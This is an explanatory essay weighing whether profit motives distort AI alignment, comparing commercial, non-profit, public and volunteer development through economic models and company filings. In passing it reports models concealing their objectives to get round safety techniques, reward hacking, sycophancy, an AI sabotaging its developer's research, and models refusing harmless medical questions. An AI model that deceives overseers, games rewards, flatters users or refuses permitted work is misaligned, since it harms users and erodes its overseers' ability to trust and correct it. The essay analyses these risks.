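# Do commercial incentives distort AI alignment? The case for and against non-profit, public and volunteer AI development

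## What alignment work is and who pays for it

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend and avoid causing serious harm. It includes research, training, testing and deciding whether to release a system. Companies that sell AI systems do or fund most of this work. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both employ alignment researchers, and both depend on revenue from the models those researchers study. People disagree about whether this arrangement skews the work towards what sells, and whether charities, governments or volunteers would do better.

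Researchers also disagree about what "alignment" covers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found two camps that seldom work together, with 83 per cent of co-author links joining people in the same camp. The safety camp treats alignment as the problem of controlling a capable system so that it does not pursue goals its makers did not intend, while the ethics camp treats it as a problem of justice and asks whose interests a system serves. Any assessment of commercial incentives has to consider both, because a company could address one camp's concerns well and neglect the other's.

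### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that produces text a fragment at a time, using billions of adjustable numbers known as weights or parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides its development into stages. In the first, developers gather a huge amount of text from the internet and clean it. They can already do some alignment work at this stage, for instance by removing passages that contain dangerous knowledge about biological weapons.

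Pretraining comes next. The model predicts the next word in a passage, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the weights to make similar predictions slightly better. This repeats over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions, tell the truth or refuse dangerous requests.

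Those habits come mostly from post-training. Developers give the model examples of good answers to imitate, and they also use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a person or program gives it a score (the reward signal), and an algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores reflect which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program does the scoring, for example by checking whether code passes its tests. Either way, the score captures only part of what the developers want. If training relies too heavily on human approval, the model can become sycophantic, flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of truth or their interests.

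Developers train a model, test it for dangerous abilities and bad conduct, and repeat until the results satisfy them. They also add software around the model, such as filters that block harmful requests. A company can then keep the model for its own staff, sell access while the weights stay on its servers, or publish the weights. Publishing them makes it an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall the weights after that, and users can remove the safeguards more easily. After any release, developers watch how people use the system and use what they learn in later updates.

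### Where money could matter

A commercial incentive is a reason to choose one option over another because it brings revenue, users, investment or market share. Such incentives could affect alignment at three points in the sequence above: which problems researchers choose, which behaviour training rewards, and whether a developer releases a model or discloses facts about it.

AI laboratories have to divide staff and compute, the chip time that experiments need, among research problems. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that splits its compute among serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer, so that more for one use means less for the others. Anthropic describes its own compute to investors as "a single, fungible pool". From one leading laboratory's 2026 accounts, Gan estimates that at least 73 per cent of its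 compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. The model assumes a starting share of 5 per cent for safety, but this is not a measured figure, and the share is hard to define because research that makes a model safer can also make it more capable. The choice among safety problems may matter as much as the total spent on them, since a company has a stronger reason to study failures that drive customers away than failures that harm people who are not its customers.

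Training makes a model produce more of whatever scores well, so the result depends on who or what awards the score. If raters prefer confident, agreeable answers, the model will give more of them. If a company counts a user's return the next day as a success, the model will do more of what brings users back. The same process can serve the public when customers pay for accuracy, so a commercial incentive does not by itself show whether training will help or harm the public.

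Release decisions affect revenue more directly. A company that delays a model for extra tests risks losing market share to less cautious rivals, a trade-off that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among the main obstacles to managing AI risk. Disclosure can also hurt a company's business, because a full account of training data or failed tests helps competitors and may worry customers. But companies also have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as keeping their models secure, and outsiders cannot tell from silence alone which reason applies.

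### Distortion, and why it is hard to observe

A company's interest and the public's may differ because of externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction and so are not included in the price. When someone uses an AI system to make a fake sexual image of a real person, the harm falls on the victim, not on the seller or the user. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) notes that AI also has large external benefits, such as innovation that spreads through the economy, but calls AI safety "one giant negative externality" because a catastrophic failure at one company would threaten everybody. Anthropic's prospectus similarly warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan,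 2026). Most of the people exposed to those risks are not Anthropic's customers.

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to keep anyone from using. A published method for detecting deception in AI models would be one. The laboratory that paid for it would get a small part of the benefit, and its rivals would get the rest free. Markets therefore tend to produce too little work of this kind, or its inventors keep it secret.

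Distortion is the gap between the alignment choices an organisation makes and those the same people would make if only public benefit counted. In a hypothetical example, a company can test a model for one more month before release. The delay would cost the company $50 million in profit, and the tests would avert an expected $200 million of harm, of which $20 million would otherwise fall on the company through lawsuits and lost business. The company would therefore make more money by releasing now. For the public, much of the lost profit simply moves to a rival, so the relevant cost is the benefit that users forgo while they wait, say $30 million. Because this is less than the $200 million of harm averted, the same managers would run the tests if they counted only public benefit.

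If the model would instead bring users $300 million of benefit in that month, perhaps because doctors need it, the public-spirited choice is to release it. Distortion can therefore mean too much caution as well as too much haste. For example, a company distorts alignment if it trains its model to refuse harmless medical questions because a bad headline would hurt its business more than failing to help a thousand users. The definition also specifies "the same people", so if a team misjudges a risk that it would have misjudged equally at a charity, the mistake isn't distortion, because money did not cause it.

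Nobody can directly compare OpenAI with an otherwise identical laboratory that doesn't need income. A version of OpenAI that didn't need income would in practice lack most of the chips and probably some of the staff, so a real non-profit laboratory differs from a company in much more than motive. Outsiders also see few of the choices that matter, because developers keep much of their training and testing private.

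Even when a company's choice is visible, it can have two motives. OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, an early language model, saying that people might use it to produce abusive or deceptive text in bulk. A 2024 essay from Chatham House, a London policy institute, describes the move towards closed models and reports critics' suspicion that companies are protecting their market value as much as the public. People also disagree about what benefits the public, as the split between safety and ethics research shows. The evidence therefore has to be indirect, drawn from choices where revenue and public benefit clearly conflict and from comparisons between organisations under different pressures.

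### Sales and control are separate questions

Arguments about commercial AI often run together two things: whether a project lives by sales, and whether one organisation controls it. They vary independently.

| | One organisation controls it | Many participants share control |
|---|---|---|
| **Lives by sales or investors' hopes of a return** | A company such as OpenAI | A token-funded training network |
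| **Lives by taxes, grants or donated work** | A state or non-profit laboratory | A volunteer collaboration |

The token-funded network is the least familiar of these. It uses decentralised training, in which computers in many places train one model over ordinary internet links. People lend their machines in return for digital tokens they can sell. The tokens have value as long as buyers expect the network to make money, or expect other buyers to believe it will. No single firm has to be in charge, but every participant has a financial stake in what the model does and how soon it is released. A decentralised project can therefore still be commercial, because "decentralised" describes where the computers are, and sometimes who makes the decisions, but not who funds the work.

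A volunteer collaboration relies on peer production, in which many self-selected contributors make a shared good without prices or an employer to coordinate them. BLOOM, a language model that over 1,000 researchers helped to build, is close to this type. Chatham House offers it as proof that another path exists. A government laboratory can also have nothing to sell, but it can run a single computing facility under one director.

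Real organisations don't fit the table neatly. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI also has an unusual structure. Both still belong in the top left cell, because sales and investment fund them. A company that publishes its model weights, as Meta has, also stays in that cell because it is still a business. A volunteer project may depend on chips donated by a company, which exposes it to some commercial influence.

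### What the frontier costs

Companies dominate work on frontier models (those at or near the highest general capability available at the time), in large part because of the cost. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that these costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

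Whole-company figures are far larger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported from the company's securities filing that Anthropic took in $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $17.5 billion on operations. Its future spending commitments, mostly for computing, then stood at about $895 billion. A filing eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Four quarters of revenue at the third-quarter rate would total about $68 billion, slightly less than the amount due in those twelve months. The company is in no immediate danger of default, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit, and its revenue had grown 47 per cent in a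 single quarter. But its obligations are fixed, while its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) observed in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that too little computing capacity sends customers to competitors, and too much could leave the company without the revenue to pay for it.

A firm in that position has to keep selling, whatever its founders want. An organisation that refuses to sell has to find money on a similar scale elsewhere, work with smaller models, or use models that others have built.

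There are five competing positions on who should develop AI and how to pay for alignment. Critics of commercial development argue that pursuing revenue pulls alignment work away from the public interest. Defenders of markets argue that profit pays for alignment because customers and investors reward safe, reliable systems. Supporters of non-profit laboratories and mission-bound companies want legal duties and independent boards to put a public purpose ahead of profit. Advocates of public AI want governments to fund models, computing or services that are accountable to public bodies. Proponents of volunteer and decentralised development want many contributors to build AI together, so that no single company or state controls it.

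## The case that profit distorts alignment

The case against commercial AI development concerns the incentives that any manager of such a company faces, however well-intentioned, and it rests on four premises. Buyers pay for the qualities they notice. Much of the benefit of alignment work goes to people who aren't buyers, or comes in the future. Staff time and chips are limited, so work that brings in revenue crowds out work that doesn't. And investors and rivals leave a company too little room to resist these incentives.

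### What buyers notice

Customers judge some kinds of safety quite well. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses language models' occasional "hallucinations", invented claims presented as fact, to show how competition can help. Hallucinations cause frequent small accidents, such as a chatbot making up a company's policy, and discourage banks from relying on models for their core business. Published benchmarks let customers compare products, so a firm that solved the problem would gain a large advantage. Trout, who works for an AI insurance firm, expects competition to produce a good deal of safety work wherever failures are frequent and customers bear the loss.

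Work to prevent rare catastrophes brings no such reliable advantage. Suppose one model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of helping someone release a dangerous virus, and a rival model has none. A business that tried both for a month would see no difference. Slow harms are also hard to notice. For example, a chatbot can feed a user's delusions for weeks while each reply looks supportive.

Some alignment work makes a product less attractive. *The New AI Policy Frontier*, a 2025 essay by the policy writer Anton Leicht, argues that prevailing incentives favour obedient models and quick deployment over extensive alignment by developers. One pressure Leicht lists is that customers do not want a chatbot that keeps refusing instructions for unclear ethical reasons.

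If independent testers published a trustworthy score for catastrophic risk, business customers and insurers could ask for it, and a company could earn money by scoring well. But alignment could also become harder to measure. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, Nolan reports, that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Even a reliable score would change little unless customers cared about it, and a firm buying a coding assistant has little reason to pay extra to protect strangers from a pandemic.

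### Who gains from alignment work

The second premise concerns those strangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that developers bear only some of the potential cost of the risks from their systems. Lawsuits could make them bear more, but a company cannot pay out more than it has. Trout (2025) thought a sudden $20 billion claim could plausibly bankrupt many AI start-ups. Anthropic, at least, could now pay such a claim, since *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it has $131 billion in hand. A large enough disaster would still cost more than any company could pay, and Anthropic's prospectus concedes that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover one.

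Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else. A prospectus is meant to inform investors, so the imbalance doesn't prove that Anthropic is indifferent to the public. Chakravorti proposes a second prospectus for the public, which currently has no equivalent document.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates how much a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would spend to remove the risk that AI destroys humanity. Even using risk estimates from the very bottom of the range among AI experts, the planner would spend at least 10 per cent of all consumption every year, though the exact figure depends on how the model values extinction. Actual spending is far lower, and the paper calls the underinvestment "colossal". A shortfall this large is good evidence of an externality,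 but much weaker evidence that profit is the cause, because governments and charities also spend nowhere near 10 per cent.

Trout's evidence is more specific to the industry. Firms have extensively refined reinforcement learning from human feedback, which improves their products. Trout suspects that they neglect exploratory research, such as designs that would be safe from the start, because it costs a lot before it yields anything and rivals can copy the results. In a survey of machine-learning experts that Trout cites, 70 per cent wanted society to give safety research more or much more priority. When the question's examples included everyday faults such as biased decisions, the total stayed the same but fewer people chose "much more". Trout concludes that catastrophic risks are the neglected ones, though the survey recorded opinions, not spending.

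Company owners and staff have a personal stake in safety, since a global catastrophe would kill them too. Business customers can also push for safety out of self-interest. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that pay higher access fees for safer AI because accidents cost them money. These incentives give a company some reason to invest in safety, but no reason to count a stranger's loss as fully as its own.

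### How rewarded work crowds out the rest

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows why a company that gets some reward for safety but more for appeal may neglect safety. The paper begins with a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, but opponents thought they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the skills on the test, and that a fixed salary would be better.

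In the model, an employer hires a worker who divides effort between tasks. The employer benefits from all the work but sees only imperfect signals of it, and pays a basic wage plus a bonus that rises with those signals. In the version most relevant here, an hour of work is equally tiring on every task, so the worker spends each hour on whichever task pays most. If the employer cannot measure one task at all, work on it earns no bonus, and the worker will put all their effort into the other task if it earns any bonus.

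Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a contractor repairing a house. The homeowner can check whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure care and attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. They prove that the best bonus for punctuality is then zero. They assume people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay. A contractor on a fixed wage will do that amount and doesn't mind how it is divided between speed and care, so the homeowner can ask for both.

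Revenue works like the contractor's bonus for an AI company. It rewards product appeal, which is the measured task, but not safety that buyers cannot see, which is unmeasured. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the same economics to a model in training whose score covers only part of what its designers want. Unlike a homeowner, who can switch a contractor to a fixed wage after seeing the problem, the public cannot tell an AI company's customers to stop paying for appeal.

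An invented example shows how large the effect might be. A firm splits ten units of effort between measured appeal, *m*, and unmeasured safety, *u*. The value to society is 4√*m* + 4√*u*, where the square roots mean that each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. An even split is best for society, with a value of 17.9. But the firm earns only a quarter as much from safety as from appeal, so it maximises √*m* + 0.25√*u*. Its best split is where another unit of effort would earn the same in either use, which happens when *u* is 0.25² times *m*. The firm therefore puts about 9.4 units into appeal and 0.6 into safety, for a social value of 15.3.

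| Firm's weight on √*u* | Effort on appeal | Effort on safety | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 12.6 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 13.8 |
| 0.25 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 15.3 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 17.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 17.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 17.0 |

When a firm gives safety less weight relative to appeal, its effort on safety falls faster than the weight does. A firm that weighs safety a quarter as heavily as appeal (a weight of 0.25) gives it only about a seventeenth of its effort. Modest reforms therefore look worthwhile, since raising the weight from 0.25 to 0.5 recovers nearly two-thirds of the lost value. At a weight of 1 the distortion disappears, even though the firm is still pursuing profit, and above 1 the firm is too cautious.

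The losses also depend on how much society values safety. If safety were worth twice as much to the public, so that social value was 4√*m* + 8√*u*, the best split would be 2 and 8, with a value of 28.3. The firm's original choice of 9.4 and 0.6 would yield only 18.4. Nobody has measured the real weights, so the example shows how a distortion could arise but not how large it is.

The crowding-out premise also assumes that appeal and safety compete for effort, but Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows work on one task to make the other easier. In their general formula, the best bonus for the measured task rises and falls with *B*₁ − *B*₂(*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂). *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the benefits of slightly more measured and unmeasured work, *C*₁₂ is the effect of doing one task on the difficulty of the other, and *C*₂₂ is how fast the unmeasured task gets harder. When the tasks make each other easier, *C*₁₂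 is negative, and a stronger bonus for the measured task helps both. Human-feedback training fits this case fairly well, because it makes a model both more useful and less likely to produce harmful answers. Research on catching a model that is deceiving its developers has a less obvious commercial use.

A company can also separate the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another, with weaker bonuses for the second. A salaried safety team with its own chips follows that advice, but somebody still has to set its budget, and its chips come out of the pool that serves customers. Gan gives a scenario in which customers give up 11.5 per cent of the services they would otherwise receive during an 18-month period of very rapid progress, and the company uses the freed computing power for safety, mostly early on. The chance of catastrophe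 falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the starting risk is lower. These figures are based on a model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but in the scenario the company would lose the sales while nearly all of the benefit would go to other people.

Staff who care about the mission may resist commercial incentives. The contractor in the model has no preference between tasks, but a researcher who took a job to prevent a catastrophe does, so a small reward for other work may not sway them. In the invented example, such staff increase the weight the firm gives to safety. How far they can increase it depends on what the company can afford.

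### Whether only profit-maximisers survive

Some critics of AI companies' role in AI policy think that only profit-maximisers can stay at the frontier. They argue that the large technology firms and investors who pay for leading models will not fund a laboratory that might shelve an expensive model for the public's sake when a competitor would sell an equivalent one. A laboratory must therefore act like a profit-maximiser whatever its founders believe, or a less scrupulous one will replace it.

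Trout makes a milder version of the argument. Many AI start-ups run at a loss and depend on investors who expect fast growth. If growth stalls, a start-up will probably close or be forced to sell to owners who will pursue growth more aggressively. Managers therefore worry more about falling behind than about a rare disaster, even if the disaster would do far more harm to the public.

Anthropic's prospectus offers some support for the view that profit distorts alignment. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company will not slow frontier development by itself and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. Its core plan is to have AI do AI research, and it says it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

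OpenAI's history gives reason to doubt that staff will hold a company to its mission. AI researchers have power over their employers because California does not enforce contracts that stop people from joining competitors. In 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit arm, which was supposed to protect the mission, tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 employees used their power against the board by threatening to leave for Microsoft.

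Still, a company that needs profit does not have to maximise it. Investors cannot simply vote out Anthropic's leaders. Anthropic told regulators that trustees with no financial interest in it can choose most of its directors, and that its founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters through a share that pays them nothing. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and doubts that the trust is much of a safety body. But that criticism is about whether the founders will put safety first, which implies that they have some freedom to do so.

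Anthropic has used that freedom at least once, when it refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. A federal appeals panel upheld the designation in September. The company has warned investors that the dispute could drive customers away, but it remains at the frontier of AI development.

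Frontier companies do not always maximise profit, but competition limits how often they can make expensive choices, and which ones. Anthropic could turn away one customer and keep its place among the leading companies. Holding back a leading model while rivals released theirs would threaten that place, and Anthropic says it will not make that sacrifice alone.

### Whether safety work mainly legitimises growth

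Some people in online forums about AI risk hold a harsher view, that a company's safety work mainly serves to make its growth look acceptable to regulators, recruits and its own staff. In their account, the company supports safety projects that need few resources, but overrides them whenever they threaten a release or slow the work on capabilities. The people doing the safety work can be entirely sincere, they say, because those who object too strongly leave and the others find reasons to accept each decision. They often cite OpenAI's decision to disband its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future superhuman systems.

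The view is hard to test because its supporters can dismiss any safety measure as public relations, even an expensive one, by saying the company expects to benefit in the long run. They need to say beforehand what would change their minds, and the obvious candidate is a large sacrifice for safety. The Pentagon dispute comes close to that, and at least one proponent has shifted position slightly because of it. However, the dispute was about how a customer could use existing models, and it did not require Anthropic to delay a new one.

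Companies' statements about themselves can't settle whether profit distorts alignment, because companies adjust them to the audience. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's prospectus understates both the danger from AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, to make it sound like a normal business. Critics who suspect that companies exaggerate their caution in public have to allow that they may understate it to investors.

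A company's motive for funding safety work also matters more in decisions about release than in research. A company in a race may care more about its release dates than about a modest share of its chips, so it can fund a large safety team for selfish reasons. The team's discoveries are as useful to everyone as if a charity had paid for them. But the motive does damage when the company decides whether to release a model, because a team that exists to reassure people will struggle to say that the model should not go on sale.

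### A conflict of interest before any harm

All of these arguments predict that profit will lead to worse choices. Lange's argument in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) does not depend on this prediction. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, exercises judgement on behalf of another person who cannot easily check it. Fiduciaries owe that person loyalty, which means they may not put their own interests first.

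Lange argues that developers owe the same duty to people who use an AI assistant over weeks or months. The developer controls how the assistant behaves and what it remembers, while users cannot inspect the training and grow more dependent as they share personal information. Developers also design assistants to seem attentive and concerned for the user, which invites people to rely on them. Lange treats this as decisive, since control and dependence alone do not make employers fiduciaries of their employees. Terms of service that deny any promise of concern do not cancel the duty.

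A developer that earns money by keeping users engaged, and controls the features that affect them, has a conflict of interest wherever more engagement would be worse for the user. Lange holds that this conflict is already a breach of loyalty, whether or not anyone suffers. A trustee who puts trust money into a venture from which she profits has done wrong even if the venture succeeds, because the beneficiary was entitled to a judgement free of that interest. By this standard, evidence that users are well does not show that the company has met its duty to them.

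A company's interests conflict most clearly with its users' when it trains a model on measures tied to retention or revenue. Training on signals that track users' actual benefit creates no such conflict. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect guide to that benefit, so relying on them is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal to users if the company knows of a fault and leaves it alone because fixing it would reduce engagement.

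Fiduciary law requires people to eliminate a conflict of interest if they can. If they can't, they must neutralise it so that it doesn't influence their judgement, and if that also fails they must stop the activity. Lange suggests ways to neutralise it, including separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design training, and keeping records that outsiders can audit. Neutralising a conflict is harder in AI than in finance, where an adviser's commission is distinct from the advice. An engagement measure used in training shapes the advice itself, and the two are hard to separate with current methods.

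Lange concedes that any developer that trains on human ratings will have a problem with sycophancy, even a charity with no profit motive. Commercial interest adds a reason to leave it uncorrected. Companies can also have reasons to correct it, as OpenAI showed when it withdrew a sycophantic update to its GPT-4o model in 2025. The conflict between profit and correcting sycophancy also varies with the business model. A company that charges a flat monthly fee wants subscribers to stay, but every extra hour they spend chatting raises its computing costs.

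The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen have objected to earlier proposals to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries. They doubted that courts could enforce such duties on a huge scale, and feared that the label would displace stronger regulation. In response, Lange limits the argument to long-term use of assistants that a developer hosts, and offers it alongside regulation. Even if the argument succeeds, the duty is owed only to users, so a developer could be loyal to all its customers while its models put everyone else at risk.

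## The case that markets reward alignment

Defenders of commercial AI agree with its critics that companies pursue revenue, but argue that this gives companies a reason to align their models. A model that ignores instructions, invents facts or insults people is a bad product, so a company that wants to sell AI has to prevent these failures. A software firm will not give a coding agent (a model that writes and runs code by itself) access to systems it might wreck. Defenders add that companies face lawsuits and bad publicity when their models fail, that revenue pays for research, and that unhappy users can switch to a rival.

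### Customers and law as the source of AI's values

Some writers on AI risk predict that customers, markets and law will shape the values of AI systems more than developers' personal values will. A company that refuses to give customers what they want loses them to one that will, and both have to obey the law. These pressures already influenced how OpenAI turned GPT-4 into a product. Other people expect the pressures to stop mattering when a team builds the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work, because that team could choose the system's values. Those who trust the market think AI will instead become more general in small steps, with companies selling it under regulation at every step. If they are right, OpenAI's market and the laws it has to follow matter more than Sam Altman's character.

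Proponents admit that markets don't always reward alignment. Frontier training costs so much that few firms can do it, which leaves customers with few alternatives. A government could take over AI development, and developers could become rich enough to influence politics directly. The argument also has a gap, because markets can reward developers for giving customers things that harm other people. An advertiser, for example, might want a model that talks people into purchases they will regret.

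Law can close part of that gap. Character.AI, a chatbot company, announced new safety features after families sued it over young people's suicides. In early 2026 xAI restricted its Grok image generator after users made sexualised images of real people and California's attorney general opened an investigation. Both companies responded to pressure only after the harm had happened, and only because people could see which product was involved.

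A developer also has a selfish reason to look for less visible faults, because it uses its own models. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. A misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce faults into the training of later models. This risk gives a developer good reason to detect models that would sabotage it, but not models that would faithfully help a customer harm someone else.

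Users punish companies by leaving, but not always for reasons that favour safety. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to the strength of OpenAI's Astra, problems over data retention in Anthropic's Fable models and users' dislike of several Claude models. Retention matters for safety because a developer that keeps no record of how people use a model will struggle to detect misuse, such as a cyberattack run from a stolen account, but many businesses don't want a supplier to keep their data.

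Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a compromise, designed with more than 100 customers, that keeps the data needed to detect misuse in cloud storage the customer controls. Customers' demands therefore led to a safeguard that protects privacy better. But Anthropic also promised eligible customers that it would retain none of their data from Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system was ready, which probably made misuse harder to detect.

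Revenue also pays for the models that alignment researchers need to study. A company's own safety team can examine a frontier model before release, look at its weights and change its training. A charity would need to build such a model or get a company's permission to have the same access. *The case for AGI safety products* is a personal post by a member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. It urges people to start safety companies outside the large laboratories, but still calls the laboratories "the biggest lever" for safety work.

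### Who pays for safer models

Nikita Tsoy of INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, examines the effect of customer demand mathematically in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms. They might be travel agencies that use it as a chatbot, which lowers their costs but sometimes gives customers bad advice about cancelling a booking. The agency then loses reputation or pays a fine. Everyone maximises profit, in this order:

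1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each firm negotiates an access fee with the provider.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and prices adjust until consumers buy all of it.

Tsoy solves these steps in reverse, because each player chooses with the later steps in mind. A firm's cost per sale is *c* = *a* + *b*/*n*^β, where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model and *n* is the number of examples used in safety training. The number *b* sets the size of the extra cost from imperfect training, and β sets how quickly that extra cost falls as *n* grows.

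Suppose *a* is $4, *b* is $20 and β is 0.5, so that *n*^β is the square root of *n*. With 100 examples, accidents add $2 to the cost of each booking, for a total of $6. With 400 examples they add $1, and with 1,600 they add 50 cents. Halving the cost of accidents takes four times as many examples. If an example costs $1, going from 400 to 1,600 costs $1,200 and saves 50 cents a booking. On cost savings alone, that is worthwhile only for an agency with more than 2,400 bookings.

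In the full model, each firm has a target for total safety training and adds whatever the provider has not supplied. If the provider does more, the firms do less, but the total never falls.

Competition pushes the firms' target above the level that would maximise the industry's combined profit. A firm with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from its rivals. The firm counts those customers as a gain, but most of them were already customers of the industry. For five firms whose products are halfway between unrelated and interchangeable, with β at 0.5, Tsoy's formulas give a target 76 per cent above the industry's most profitable level. That is about 4 per cent below the best level for "market welfare", which adds consumers' gains from what they buy to the industry's profit. If the products are more alike, at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the target is 12 per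 cent above the welfare level.

However, adding competitors can reduce safety. As the number of firms grows, each sells less and has less reason to invest in safety, so total investment falls at first. It rises again once there are so many firms that the provider, whose training serves all of them, makes all of the investment.

The provider has a weaker incentive. Tsoy assumes that accidents hurt only the firms, so the provider gains from safety only through higher fees. It pays for safety training before it negotiates those fees, and then gets only part of the benefit. Suppose it gets half, the firms pay flat subscriptions, and 100 of its training examples are worth only ten of a firm's own because they fit the firm's business less closely. As long as the firms are also adding training, the provider does a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's profit. The firms make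 up the shortfall, so the chatbots are just as safe, but each firm pays separately for work the provider could have done once. The firms would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates alone.

Two other results count against common claims for markets. When firms can switch between several providers, fees fall but safety investment stays the same. Splitting the firms' existing liability with the provider also changes only the fee, because the provider passes the cost back to them. New liability raises investment if training can prevent the accidents, but if it mostly can't, the liability makes everyone's business less profitable and can reduce investment.

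The most important limit of Tsoy's model is that it excludes catastrophic risks. It covers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data and cost firms money in proportion to how much they use the AI. It does not cover a single disaster that bankrupts everyone, or an AI that conceals its faults during training. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety training never makes the product less useful, which leaves out the conflict between appeal and safety in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model.

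Market welfare also leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix and finds that counting it can, surprisingly, justify less investment in safety. This is because safer chatbots are cheaper to run, so firms use them more, and some accidents happen however much training the chatbots get. The model also leaves out people who are neither buyers nor sellers. It therefore supports the claim that firms will pay to prevent accidents that cost them money, which is narrower than the claim that markets reward alignment.

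### Companies that sell safety

Entrepreneurs could also sell safety products, such as audits, tools that test models for dangerous behaviour, software that monitors AI agents at work, and insurance. The post *The case for AGI safety products* accompanied Apollo Research's move from charitable sponsorship to a public benefit corporation, and the company now builds monitoring tools for coding agents alongside its research. The post notes that IT security is worth about 5 to 10 per cent of the IT market and suggests that AI safety could plausibly be as large. *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* similarly forecasts that a mid to high single-digit percentage of AI spending will go on risk and compliance.

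Advocates of these companies want access to investors' money. In *AI Safety Needs Startups*, Mawby and Landes put venture capital investment in AI at about $190 billion in 2025. One start-up, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, about as much as some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give in a year. Safety research may soon need such sums. According to the Apollo post, a safety organisation could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated research in 2026 or 2027.

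Mawby and Landes also value revenue as a test of whether anyone wants the work. Grant-funded researchers can spend years persuading funders and colleagues that a project matters without helping any users, and if it fails, nobody may notice. Sales also put safeguards in more places. A card payment passes through a shop's terminal, a payment processor, a card network and a bank, and any of them can stop a fraud. A request to an AI system similarly passes through filters and monitoring software that an independent company could supply. Mawby and Landes argue that once such safeguards are on sale, governments can require companies to buy them.

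According to the Apollo post, the idea depends on whether lessons from today's products will apply to much more capable systems. A monitor that stops a coding agent from deleting a database by mistake might also help to catch an agent that sabotages its owner on purpose. This is more likely if future systems resemble current ones. If they don't, turning research into a product is a distraction. The post admits that nobody has yet confirmed its case in practice. It also leaves theoretical research and most governance work to non-profits and governments, because those fields have few customers.

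Sceptics reply that customers will buy compliance or convenience instead of safety. A business that orders an audit often wants a document to show a regulator or a client, so its best choice is the cheapest audit they will accept. An auditor who keeps finding serious faults may lose business to one who doesn't. Such an audit can be worse than none because it gives people false confidence. Other buyers want a monitor that saves staff time or prevents embarrassment, and have no use for one that looks for rare sabotage.

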